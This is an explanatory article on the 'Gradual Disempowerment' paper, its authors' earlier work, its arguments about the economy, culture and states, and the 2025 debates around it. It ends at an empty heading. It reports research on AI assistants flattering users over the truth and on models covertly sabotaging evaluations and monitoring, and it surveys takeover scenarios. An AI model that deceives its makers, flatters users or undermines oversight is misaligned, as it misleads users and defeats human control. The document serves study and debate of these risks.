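# David Duvenaud's work with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger on gradual disempowerment

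## The four researchers and their work before 2025

In January 2025, David Duvenaud (University of Toronto), Jan Kulveit (Charles University, Prague), David Krueger (University of Montreal), Raymond Douglas and two other researchers published the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of their civilization step by step, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any AI seizing power. It drew attention because it denies the common assumption that people will stay in charge as long as AI systems do what their owners tell them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud in 2025 for the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, sorted its readers into those who thought it described an underrated problem, those who thought its scenarios very unlikely, and those who thought them likely but not necessarily undesirable.

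### Alignment, AGI and existential risk

Developers train modern AI systems on data and on people's ratings of their answers, rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and a system may learn something other than what they meant. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, including Duvenaud, found that five leading AI assistants consistently favoured what the user already believed over what was true, probably in part because the people rating answers preferred agreement. Alignment research tries to close this kind of gap between what people want from a system and what it does. The simplest case, called single-single alignment, involves one AI and one person or organization giving it instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses "alignment" more broadly, to mean the degree to which an AI, an economy or a state gives humans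 what they want.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans do, and "post-AGI" describes the world after it exists. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, which may include humanity surviving with no say over its future. Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a fairly sudden takeover, in which a very capable system with the wrong goals deceives its makers and escapes their control. All four researchers knew that scenario well, and Duvenaud spent more than a year working on it at an AI company. Each had also come to think, by a different route, that it left something out.

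### Duvenaud, from probability to AI safety

For most of his career, Duvenaud worked on machine learning methods with no particular connection to safety. His doctoral thesis at Cambridge was on Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to whole functions and so can be used to estimate a model's uncertainty between data points. After two years at Harvard, he joined the University of Toronto in 2016. His best-known paper, *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018), written with Ricky Chen, Yulia Rubanova and Jesse Bettencourt, won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The model it describes learns a rule for how data should change from moment to moment, *dh/dt = f(h, t)*, and uses a standard equation solver to compute the result, instead of passing the data through a fixed stack of layers as an ordinary neural network does.

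In February 2022, in *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Vael Gates (2022) asked Duvenaud what the world might look like in fifty years or more. He expected most people to be economically marginal even before AI clearly surpassed them, because employers have a strong incentive to replace unruly, unreliable humans. He liked that present-day civilization "really does need people to run it," so that a street cleaner, for example, contributes something. He thought people would inevitably end up without power if they stopped being useful, and compared them to monkeys, whose future now depends on decisions they have no part in.

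That is recognizably the core of the 2025 argument, almost three years early, though Duvenaud mixed it with other concerns. He told Gates that he worried about both machines and ordinary institutions running out of control, and wondered why people in AI safety did not talk more about runaway governments and social movements. He saw North Korea as proof that a terrible regime can be stable for seventy years. He thought incompetence had usually saved people elsewhere from governments of that kind, and that AI would make control easier. He had no worked-out mechanism, and no separate account of what AI might do to culture.

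He also did not think the idea was his own. He said he had read a lot of Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, two researchers who had written about slow losses of control, and he summarized what he thought their accounts had in common. In that summary, people notice too late that opaque systems they cannot trust are making most of civilization's decisions. Anyone who resists loses out economically, switching the systems off would be ruinous, and people with a stake in the status quo push the critics aside. At the end of the interview, he was unsure whether his views were mainstream or unusual among safety researchers.

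In 2022 Duvenaud described himself as a "hanger-on" to the AI safety world. He had spent several hundred hours on safety research and could not point to a concrete contribution. He thought the practical alignment work at companies such as Anthropic would never produce agents as aligned as people would like, but that it was also about the best thing anyone could be doing. He soon joined in, and in 2023 he published *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* with Dami Choi and Yonadav Shavit. The paper describes a protocol that would let a developer prove to an outside inspector what data had gone into a model.

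From June 2023 to October 2024 Duvenaud took leave from Toronto to work at Anthropic. By his account, he led a team of five that built evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour) to meet the commitments the company had published in its Responsible Scaling Policy about managing the dangers of more capable models. The team had to consider that a capable model might interfere with these tests. *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), by Joe Benton, Misha Wagner and colleagues, with Duvenaud as last author, set out tests of whether a model could covertly undermine efforts to measure its abilities, to monitor it, or to decide whether to release it. The results for Anthropic's model Claude suggested that minimal precautions were enough for now and that stronger ones would probably be necessary soon.

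Duvenaud had worked on alignment inside a leading lab before he argued that solving it would not be enough. He did not think alignment was a distraction, and he told Wiblin that research on sudden loss of control was still "massively underinvested in". But he was also concerned about what would happen after alignment was solved. He said in the same interview that he got started partly by asking people at different labs how an aligned AGI, once built, would end up running the country or the world. He expected the government to demand a version that never refused an order, and the labs to give way. Duvenaud later wrote that in two years of putting such questions to people at the major labs, he had found almost no thought-out picture of a good post-AGI future. This is one person's report of private conversations, and a lab could have had plans that its staff did not discuss.

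### Krueger and the problem of many systems

Duvenaud had been reading Andrew Critch, who was also David Krueger's co-author. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch and Krueger examined a long list of technical research areas and asked whether progress in each would make human survival more likely. They treated the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which a person hands a task to a system. For that to go well, the person must be able to understand the system, instruct it, and control it when instructions fail.

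Most safety research, both then and later, dealt with one person delegating to one system. Critch and Krueger argued that once anyone can delegate safely to a single powerful AI, other people will soon want a share in controlling it, and other organizations will build their own. Many systems will then act for many people with different aims, which creates new ways to fail. For example, even if every company in an industry has an AI that faithfully pursues its interests, each company may still have to cut corners because its rivals do, and the industry can end up in a state none of the owners wanted. Engineers would not find this problem by checking the systems one at a time, because each system is working as intended.

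The 2020 report defined "prepotent" AI as AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which humanity could not stop. Among the conditions that might lead people to deploy such AI unsafely, Critch and Krueger listed the economic displacement of humans and human enfeeblement, in which people become less capable as they rely on machines. The report treated both as background hazards that made a disaster with prepotent AI more likely. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses both too, but it focuses on displacement and treats it as something that could itself cause a disaster.

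Lee Fang, in *Podcast Episode*, introduced Krueger as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal. Krueger draws a blunter practical conclusion than his co-authors tend to. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Krueger wears T-shirts at NeurIPS reading "Just don't build AGI" and hands out stickers. Duvenaud agreed that a delay would be good if everybody could coordinate on one, but he doubted that this was feasible and feared that a delay would in practice move the work into government programmes.

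### Kulveit, ACS and agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit came from physics, where he had studied networks and phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in the behaviour of large collections of simple parts. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and in 2022 launched the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University. Tomáš Gavenčiak was the other principal, and the group's funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund. ACS set out to develop formal theories for situations that other alignment researchers were neglecting, especially systems with many human and artificial agents. Critch and Krueger had also drawn attention to such systems. Kulveit was particularly interested in how different levels of a system interact, as two of his essays show.

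The first idea is hierarchical agency, which Kulveit set out in an essay in late 2024. A firm behaves in many ways like an agent. It makes plans, signs contracts, defends itself against rivals and keeps going when its founders retire. It is also made up of agents, since its staff have plans of their own. States, churches and political movements have the same structure. Game theory gives a precise language for dealings between agents on one level, such as two firms fixing prices or two employees competing for a promotion. Kulveit complained that there was no comparable language for the vertical relation between a firm and the people who make it up. Such a language would make it possible to say exactly what it means for a firm to serve its staff, or to use them up, or for a few of the staff to capture the firm for their own ends. Without it, a claim like "the state is becoming less aligned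 with its citizens" remains metaphorical.

The essay is more a request for a theory than a theory itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* adopted its perspective but did not supply the missing mathematics. The paper's description of an economy or a state as "aligned", which may seem odd to some readers, puts Kulveit's question about wholes and parts in everyday terms.

The second idea concerns conflict within a single person. In *The Self-Unalignment Problem*, Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) argued that people want conflicting things, which complicates the usual picture of alignment, in which an AI should do what a human wants. Someone might want to spend less time on social media and also, at eleven at night, want to keep scrolling. "Do what the user wants" doesn't specify how an assistant should handle this conflict. If it learns from clicks, it will serve the second wish. If it learns from New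 Year's resolutions, it will serve the first and may become a nag. It could also resolve the conflict by influencing the person until only one of the wishes was left, which looks a lot like manipulation.

The choice matters little with a weak assistant. Kulveit fears that a powerful AI extrapolating from a person's conflicting values could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. Even if a truly aligned AI noticed the conflict and asked the person about it, the answer would depend on which part of the person it asked, when it asked, and how it phrased the question. Countries pose the same problem on a larger scale, since they are even less unified than a person. Kulveit therefore has a reason to doubt that single-single alignment would be enough, separate from Krueger's concern about many people and many systems, because the conflict exists even with one person and one AI.

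### Douglas, and how the project began

Raymond Douglas was at Telic Research when the joint paper appeared. According to a profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Douglas later became a senior researcher at ACS and studies the societal effects of powerful AI and how agency works in AI systems. The same profile notes that Douglas published epidemiology research and advised the British government during the COVID-19 pandemic. The other two authors were Nora Ammann, whom Forethought's research podcast *ForeCast* later introduced as working at the British research agency ARIA, and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus.

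The evidence on whether Duvenaud originated the paper is mixed. By record, he is the most senior machine learning researcher in the group, he has given long interviews about the paper, and in his field the last author is often the person who led the project. But Kulveit and Douglas are the equal first authors, a place that normally goes to the people who did most of the work. The 2022 interview shows that Duvenaud already held the economic part of the argument, and his questions to the labs explain why he cared about it, but neither shows who proposed a joint paper. He told Wiblin that Kulveit had pushed for and developed the argument about culture. Critch and Krueger probably influenced the group too, given what Duvenaud had been reading, though he named Critch and not the 2020 report.

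None of the four came to the subject as an economist, historian or political scientist, although the paper makes claims in all three fields. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he was a computer scientist and an amateur in these matters, and that he hoped his "insultingly naive" analysis would bait the experts into producing a better one.

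## The January 2025 paper and its argument

Kulveit and Douglas, the equal first authors, wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) with Ammann, Turan, Krueger and Duvenaud. In July 2025 the six published a shorter, eleven-page version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at ICML, a major machine learning conference. ICML accepts position papers, which defend a view, as well as papers that report results. The January paper contains no experiment or formal model, so its case depends on whether its claims about institutions are true and together support its conclusion.

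### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims about "societal systems", the large structures that organize human life, chiefly the economy, culture and states.

1. Societal systems at present give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue. This is an observation, and readers in badly governed countries may find it a generous one.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and they also benefit from the fact that the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Anyone can observe the voting. That the need for people matters so much is an inference, and a hard one to check, because no society has ever done without them.
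3. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, people will lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want. This is a prediction, and most of the argument hangs on it.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people have. This prediction starts from a familiar observation, for example that a website can profit by keeping its users awake.
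5. The systems depend on each other, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others. That money buys political influence is an observation. That the losses would outrun people's efforts to correct them is a prediction.
6. If the systems all drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This is an inference from everything before it, and the authors call the result an existential catastrophe.

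The list assumes that AI will become good enough and cheap enough to replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption these accounts share. The list also includes nothing about an AI that wants power. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors wrote that they were interested in the process in good part because it makes a takeover more likely, and conceded that the paper had not spelled out the connection.

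### The economy

The paper calls deliberate human steering "explicit alignment", and its economic example is coffee. People like coffee and will pay for it, so companies grow, ship and sell it without the government ordering them to. According to the paper, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year, so most production is a fairly direct response to what people want to buy. People can also steer the economy by striking or by boycotting companies they disapprove of.

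Implicit alignment is a system's tendency to serve human interests because it needs people in order to function. The coffee trade needs pickers, drivers, accountants and baristas, and it has to pay them. About 60% of US income goes to labour, and this funds much of what people spend on coffee and everything else. Employers also have reasons to want workers who are healthy, literate and reliable. All of this can happen even if employers don't care about human welfare.

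One percentage measures spending and the other measures income, so it makes no sense to add them. They describe a loop in which people earn money by being useful, and their spending then determines what companies make. If people stop being useful, most of them lose that income and, with it, their influence over what companies make.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to break the loop. A company whose rivals use cheaper and faster AI must do the same or lose business, even if its owners would rather keep their staff. A company can also copy a trained AI system immediately, while training a person takes years. Some of the damage could come early, because a student who expects AI to read X-rays has little reason to spend a decade learning to do it, and a hospital has little reason to pay for the training.

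Earlier machines displaced workers too, and most of those workers or their children found other work. The authors think AI may be different because it could also take the new jobs. It could take over decisions as well as tasks, including what a company invests in and which supplier it uses, so fewer of the people with nominal authority over the economy would exercise it.

How much people would suffer from this depends on whether their income falls or only their share of total income. In an invented example, a country's 10 million working adults produce 500 billion dollars a year and receive 300 billion of it, or 60%, in wages. AI then raises output to 2,000 billion and wages to 400 billion. The average worker earns 40,000 dollars instead of 30,000 and can buy more than before. But wages have fallen to 20% of output, and companies will increasingly make what the recipients of the other 80%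 want. Those recipients may at first be mostly human shareholders.

The paper calls this relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off, or even get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure basic needs or freedoms in an enormously productive economy. They need land, water, energy and a tolerable climate, and someone whose work is worth almost nothing would have to bid for these against automated companies with other uses for them. The authors argue that a loss of influence could lead to extinction through the same competition. They point out that human flourishing takes up a substantial part of the world's resources, so a future economy would not provide it by accident.

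### Culture

The argument about culture, which Duvenaud credited to Kulveit, is more speculative than the one about markets, where economists can track prices and wages. It treats beliefs, customs, stories and art as things that evolve, because they vary and the ones people copy more tend to survive. Until now, every idea has needed people to remember it and pass it on, so a belief that kills its believers, or leads them to have no children, tends to die out. This filter is weak, as the long histories of war and persecution show, but it removes some of the worst possibilities.

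AI systems can now write stories, choose which ones people see, and summarize them for people who do not read them. As they take on more of this work, an idea could spread from one AI to another without suiting any human. People would still take part, but as an audience for material that machines mass-produce and adjust to each person's weaknesses. "Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that AI friends, which are always available and never bored, may outcompete human ones. People who spend less time with each other have fewer chances to form opinions together or organize around them.

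Kulveit had sketched this almost two years earlier. *Cyborg Periods* (2023), an ACS essay that Rose Hadshar mostly wrote from Kulveit's ideas, considered what would happen if machines came to produce most new ideas. Cultural change would then take place in computers rather than brains, "leading to different selection pressures". The essay also described a possible ideology that treats ceding power to AIs as virtuous, though it added that predicting successful ideologies is very hard. The 2025 paper develops the idea without making it much easier to test. Culture has no measure equivalent to labour's share of income. People have complained for centuries that new media were corrupting them, so any such measure would need to separate a real loss of influence from ordinary dislike of new things.

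### States

A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this gives people influence over it that does not depend on the constitution. A government that ruins its citizens collects less tax. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can leak or lose documents. Voting is a form of explicit alignment, but it also depends partly on this need, because a government that ignored an election would still have to find people willing to carry out its orders.

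Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could let a state live on taxes from AI companies, police its territory with automated systems and leave administration to software. Such a state might run well by its own standards, with short queues and little crime, and still have little reason to listen to its citizens. Elections could continue for a long time, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring voters and better tools for influencing what they think before they vote. Laws might also become so complicated that only AI could understand them, which would make it hard for citizens even to say what they objected to.

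The paper's precedent is the rentier state, political scientists' term for a country whose government is funded mainly by a resource such as oil rather than by its people's work. Such governments often give their citizens little say, and one common explanation is that they do not need their citizens' money. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies this directly to AI. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and states that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudis live comfortably but have almost no say in who governs them, so Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

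Oil states are also an incomplete precedent. Norway was a democracy before it found large oil reserves and has remained a healthy one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's financial independence from its people, at least for some decades. But even the richest oil state needs human police, soldiers and clerks, though it may hire some of them from abroad. A state that had automated those jobs as well would depend on its citizens less than any oil state has, so the historical record may understate the danger.

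### How protecting people in one system can weaken them in another

One system could be used to correct another. For example, if the economy stops paying people, voters can ask the state to tax AI and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues worry that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profits on influencing policy and public opinion, putting pressure on the state and the culture that are supposed to correct the economy. They also worry that even a successful correction may leave people dependent on whoever provides it, a problem they call a shifted burden.

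Suppose that wages in the invented country later fall to 100 billion dollars, or 10,000 per adult, while output stays at 2,000 billion. The state taxes the AI companies and uses 400 billion of the revenue to pay every adult 40,000 dollars a year. The average adult now has 50,000 dollars before tax, up from 30,000 before AI arrived, so the policy is a great success by the usual measures.

The state's interests have changed, however. Suppose it takes 30% of wages in tax in both economies. In the old economy, each adult paid 9,000 dollars a year, so the state would have lost 9 billion if a million of them had gone on strike or left the country for a year. In the new economy, each adult pays 3,000 dollars a year and receives 40,000 from the state. If a million emigrate, the state loses 3 billion in tax but saves 40 billion in payments, a net gain of 37 billion a year. A strike would cost it very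 little. The state can also put pressure on its citizens by threatening to withhold the payment, which makes up four fifths of a person's income.

Citizens would be much poorer without the payments, so this arithmetic does not make the payments a mistake. But citizens would be relying on politics alone for something their usefulness used to secure, when the state needed them less in every other way. *Token Taxes* concludes that legislators should pass taxes on AI soon, before governments lose their incentive to do so. An early law would help only if later governments kept it, and their reasons for not passing such a law would also be reasons to change it.

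The idea that problems in different systems aggravate each other was part of ACS's programme from the start. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022) criticised research that studied one relationship at a time, such as the one between an AI and its developers, and assumed the rest of the world would take care of itself. It listed Critch and Krueger's work on situations involving many people and many AIs among the research closest to its own. The announcement came two and a half years before the January 2025 paper and is stronger evidence of Krueger's influence on the project than anything in Duvenaud's interviews.

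### Four kinds of remedy

The paper's first proposal is to measure the problem. Governments and researchers could track how much of the economy AI systems run, how much time people spend with AI rather than with each other, and how much AI shapes the writing of laws. These measurements would not stop disempowerment, but without them people might argue for years about whether it had begun.

Another approach is to limit AI's influence directly. Laws could require humans to make certain critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax the revenue they generate. Every such limit has drawbacks, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind countries that do not. A tax on AI could also shift the problem elsewhere, depending on who controls the money.

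The authors also want to strengthen people's influence, so that people need less protection. They suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, rules that require AI systems to produce output people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests as a good lawyer would. Delegates might help people keep up with institutions that have become too fast and complicated for them. But relying on delegates would also hand over more human judgement to AI, so this remedy involves some of the substitution that causes the problem.

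Finally, Duvenaud and his co-authors call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole civilization aligned with the people in it. The other measures depend on this research, because a government cannot sensibly decide which human roles to protect without some picture of a world in which AI is very capable and people still matter. The co-authors think nobody has such a picture yet, and they expect research on it to draw on economics, political science, history and ecology as well as computer science.

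This too had roots in the authors' earlier work. The ACS announcement had given three main examples of research, one of which was "ecosystems of AI services", in which no single AI is strong enough to take over. In the same month, someone asked on the forum LessWrong whether anyone was working on the alignment of social systems (*Is civilizational alignment on the table*, 2022). Someone replied by pointing to ACS and to the AI Objectives Institute, where Turan later worked. The 2025 paper gave researchers on the subject a clearer problem to solve.

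Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", and they repeated this in the plain-language summary of *Position* six months later. They describe their own proposals only as ways of slowing or averting the process.

### What was new

Several writers had already described slow catastrophes from AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasted sudden, decisive disasters with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms interact until society becomes fragile. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack the power grid. A further shock then causes civilization to collapse beyond recovery.

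In both papers, harm spreads through connected economic and political systems and need not come from one dramatic event. But Kasirzadeh describes systems that fail, while Kulveit and colleagues fear systems that may keep working very well. Gradual disempowerment needs no trigger, and a central case would be a thriving economy that has no use for people. This difference affects what a government should watch for. Making systems more resilient would help against the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but might do nothing for people whom those systems no longer serve.

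The closest forerunner of the paper's argument about the economy is a story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale AI risks by who is responsible for them. In the story, companies buy software that helps managers and then find that it can do the managers' jobs. Companies that keep human workers fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Life gets better for most people at first, and goods become cheap. By the time people realize that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, society depends on the web too heavily to switch it off safely.

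The 2025 paper describes the same competitive pressure, early prosperity and late discovery. Critch and Russell, however, treat governments mainly as regulators who cannot keep up, and they give culture almost no role. Kulveit and colleagues explain how the regulators could lose their own reasons to act. They also explain more generally why economies and states have served people at all, which makes the production web one case of a wider problem.

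Paul Christiano had described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019), in terms that would largely fit the 2025 paper. He argued that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime or increasing profit, which are only stand-ins for what people want. As AI pursues these goals more powerfully, the figures improve while actual conditions get worse. Police forces learn to hide crimes, and investors own ever more on paper while advisers manipulate them into thinking they affect the world. Christiano expected that a state that slowed this process would fall behind economically and militarily, and that there might never be a moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong.

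Christiano presented these as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning if people cannot build AI that tries to do what they want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if that problem were solved, because the owners of loyal AIs would still have to keep up with their competitors. The paper's main contribution is to combine this claim with an account of implicit alignment across the economy, culture and the state, which no one had done before. An obvious objection is that people with loyal and very capable AI advisers might see the problem coming and ask for help with it.

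## Objections in 2025 and how the authors replied

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected on LessWrong on 30 January 2025, the day Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper. He doubted that people would lose control in the way the paper describes if developers solved single-single alignment with a small "alignment tax", meaning that making an AI faithful added little expense and reduced its performance only slightly. He did not predict that anyone would solve alignment.

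### The case for loyal advisers

Greenblatt considered a case in which anyone can have an AI that does what its user wants and is about as capable and cheap as one that doesn't. He expected people to ask such an AI what was going to happen to them and, if the answer was bad, what to do about it. They could also have AI representatives bargain, invest and lobby for them, so their own slowness would matter less. If these representatives can compete with less scrupulous rivals, at least some people should stay in power, since hardly anyone wants to lose it.

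Greenblatt credited the reasoning to earlier comments by Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy. The claim that loyal representatives can keep up is close to Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which says that people with aligned AI can copy whatever a rival AI does to gain influence, such as building factories or hiring lobbyists. A group that starts with 60% of the world's resources should therefore end up with roughly 60% of the influence over the future.

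Christiano recognized that people also want things other than influence. In his example, an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and humans have 99%, but the AI spends everything on influencing the future while humans spend only a tenth. The AI's 1% then competes with 9.9% from humans, so it ends up with nearly 10% of the influence. Christiano considered this a one-time loss, which the majority might partly reverse by taxing savers. One commenter applied the same reasoning to people who ignore their AI's advice. If only 1% of people listened, human influence might fall a hundredfold but would not disappear, and those who listened could help the others.

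A hundredfold loss would still count as severe relative disempowerment in the paper's terms. Greenblatt and the authors could therefore describe such a future in the same way and still disagree on whether it proved the paper right.

### Three different replies

Duvenaud conceded that the paper had not directly addressed the objection. He thought the main question was how much it would cost to coordinate against a race to the bottom. Suppose each of ten companies would pay $15 million a year to keep people in charge of its big decisions, provided the other nine did the same. If inspecting each other costs $5 million per company, good advisers should be able to arrange a deal. If it costs $25 million, they will correctly say the deal isn't worth it, and all ten companies will hand over decisions they would have preferred to keep.

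Duvenaud's reply leaves the matter open, because better AI might make inspections cheaper. Later in 2025, in the discussion of Tom Davidson's critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Duvenaud agreed that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers now.

He was drawing on a comment by the researcher Steven Byrnes in the January discussion. Byrnes had suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences will not make them wiser. If someone wants to avoid causing trouble, or to leave a cherished belief unquestioned, an obedient AI will help with that, even if the person ends up miserable or dead. Developers could instead build an AI that made its users wiser, but it would influence them by design, and the developers would have to get it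 right the first time. Byrnes also gave the optimistic case and did not settle on either view.

Kulveit answered Byrnes by returning to the problem of people's conflicting wishes. He recalled discussing it with Christiano years earlier and finding it close to the root of their disagreement. He did not trust the suggestion that people could leave the problem for future AI systems to solve. But he noted that AI systems already extrapolate from people's values, sometimes with surprisingly sane results, and allowed that "maybe we will get lucky".

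Kulveit replied to Greenblatt that individuals will not be the main users of powerful AI. He argued that most systems will serve companies, governments and other institutions, which already constrain the leaders who seem to run them. An AI could therefore do exactly what it was built to do and still not serve any particular person.

In his response to Davidson, Kulveit described two possibilities for the AI systems of the US government. If they are loyal to the state in general, officials will rubber-stamp decisions they have no real power over. If they are loyal to the president, the country will move from a republic towards a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expected both citizens and the state to resist. Davidson asked why the officials in the first case would not notice what was happening and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's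 formal aims, such as protecting its people.

Kulveit pointed to the British monarchy. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. One commenter objected that kings had not lost their power so quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. The example shows that an office can outlast its power, but it is weaker evidence that rulers will lose power without a fight, which is what Kulveit needed to show.

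Krueger replied in January that institutions are dysfunctional and that competition penalizes anyone who stops to take advice. Very fast advisers would shorten the delay, but following their advice could still be expensive, for example if they told a company to give up its most profitable product.

In the discussion of Davidson's essay, a co-author, probably Krueger, argued that people might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over their domain afterwards. Each person who accepted would put pressure on the others, because those who refused might not stay competitive long enough to benefit from their patience. Even people who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

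The same co-author's "true objection", however, was that the alignment tax would be large. Companies might know how to build a faithful AI but be unable to afford to use it. This contradicts Greenblatt's starting assumption. A large alignment tax could be a good reason to worry about the future, but it doesn't show that people would lose control if faithful AI were cheap.

Greenblatt answered that selfish power-seeking, which requires much less of people than wisdom or public spirit, would be enough for some humans to stay in control. This is also a good answer to much of what Duvenaud and Krueger said, because a race to the bottom can ruin most participants and still have a human winner. To show that the winners would lose control too, the authors need something like Kulveit's claim about institutions or the hundred-year bargain. Those claims would distinguish gradual disempowerment from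 ordinary oligarchy, and they have the least evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz was among the more receptive readers. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treated gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers aligned AI to its users and makers, and thought humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

### Misaligned AI, or power in a few hands

Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, made a broader version of Greenblatt's objection. He argued that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He thought that scenarios in which every human loses power despite aligned AI were coherent, but guessed that they were about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

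Much of the argument was about money. Davidson accepted that wages would disappear, but said that by default humans would own the companies and superhuman AI could invest on their behalf. Kulveit replied that it might be hard to invest in the right things during radical technological change, and that both property and redistribution depend on the state. Davidson said both already depend on it completely, and asked what would be different.

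Duvenaud, answering for Kulveit, argued that a pensioner who loses her pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, she can't earn more. If everyone lives on investments or payments, having them seized even once could be fatal. Duvenaud later told Wiblin that people who relied on a government basic income might feel forced to become full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more.

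Duvenaud also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good the advice they received. One commenter replied that the same rules would restrict AIs at least as much. Duvenaud thought that AIs inside a successful company could copy themselves quickly and build on their advantage. The commenter did not see why people with AI assistance and the same access would fall behind. The restriction seems to support Davidson's position better than Duvenaud's, since it most directly makes a small group of human investors richer.

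They also disagreed about whether AIs could accumulate wealth. Davidson expected competition between AIs, which are quick to copy, to push their wages down to about the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Duvenaud thought the same argument would prove that companies can never grow, because competition should hold their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson agreed that AI wages might not fall quite that far, but expected them to come close. Both assumed that AIs would earn wages, which depends on whether the law lets them own anything. Replying to a different critic in January, one of the paper's authors had named AI rights as the protection most likely to break down first, but warned that the co-authors might not agree.

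Davidson's position moved furthest on culture. He had argued that if people kept their money, they would keep control of culture, because producers would have to make what they wanted. Kulveit objected that this treats people's wants as fixed, although culture largely forms them. For example, he thought anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan had influenced the opinions of Elon Musk, the world's richest person, although their owners had less than a ten-millionth of Musk's wealth. Davidson answered that Musk had remained exceptionally productive and powerful, and that humans would own the AIs producing culture. Duvenaud replied that people already produce clickbait because it pays, and that owning the AIs would not stop them.

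Another commenter suggested a limit to what AI could do here. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostility to it, partly because its own defenders were less witty. AI might make wit so easy to produce that 1% of the world's content-producing systems could entertain people nearly as well as the other 99%. People could then choose the side they preferred, and the richer side would gain little from its extra output.

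By the end, Davidson agreed that culture would shift towards handing over power even if people kept their wealth, probably because of ordinary economic competition. He thought the danger was better described as "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI". He had already sketched a version in which people come to accept systems that divert more than 99% of the resources they use to worthless ends. These systems never try to seize power, but people have to use them to compete. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought it unlikely.

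He was also not persuaded that connections between the economy, culture and the state make the danger worse. If the three systems start out serving people, he asked, why wouldn't they keep each other that way? A co-author, probably Krueger, thought the feedback could go in either direction, and was most concerned about a culture that praised people for handing power to AI quickly. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the feedback is sure to protect people, but it does not show that the feedback is likely to harm them, which the paper's argument requires.

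Davidson also thought that much of the work could wait, because people would be able to watch a gradual process and use AI to respond, whereas a sudden takeover has to be prevented in advance. Millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans, might also correct the remaining faults in alignment within a few years. In a later, undated comment about AI risk in general, Douglas was less optimistic about reacting to problems than about preparing for them, because much of the work has to happen in sequence and people may be losing leverage as time passes.

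### Whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad

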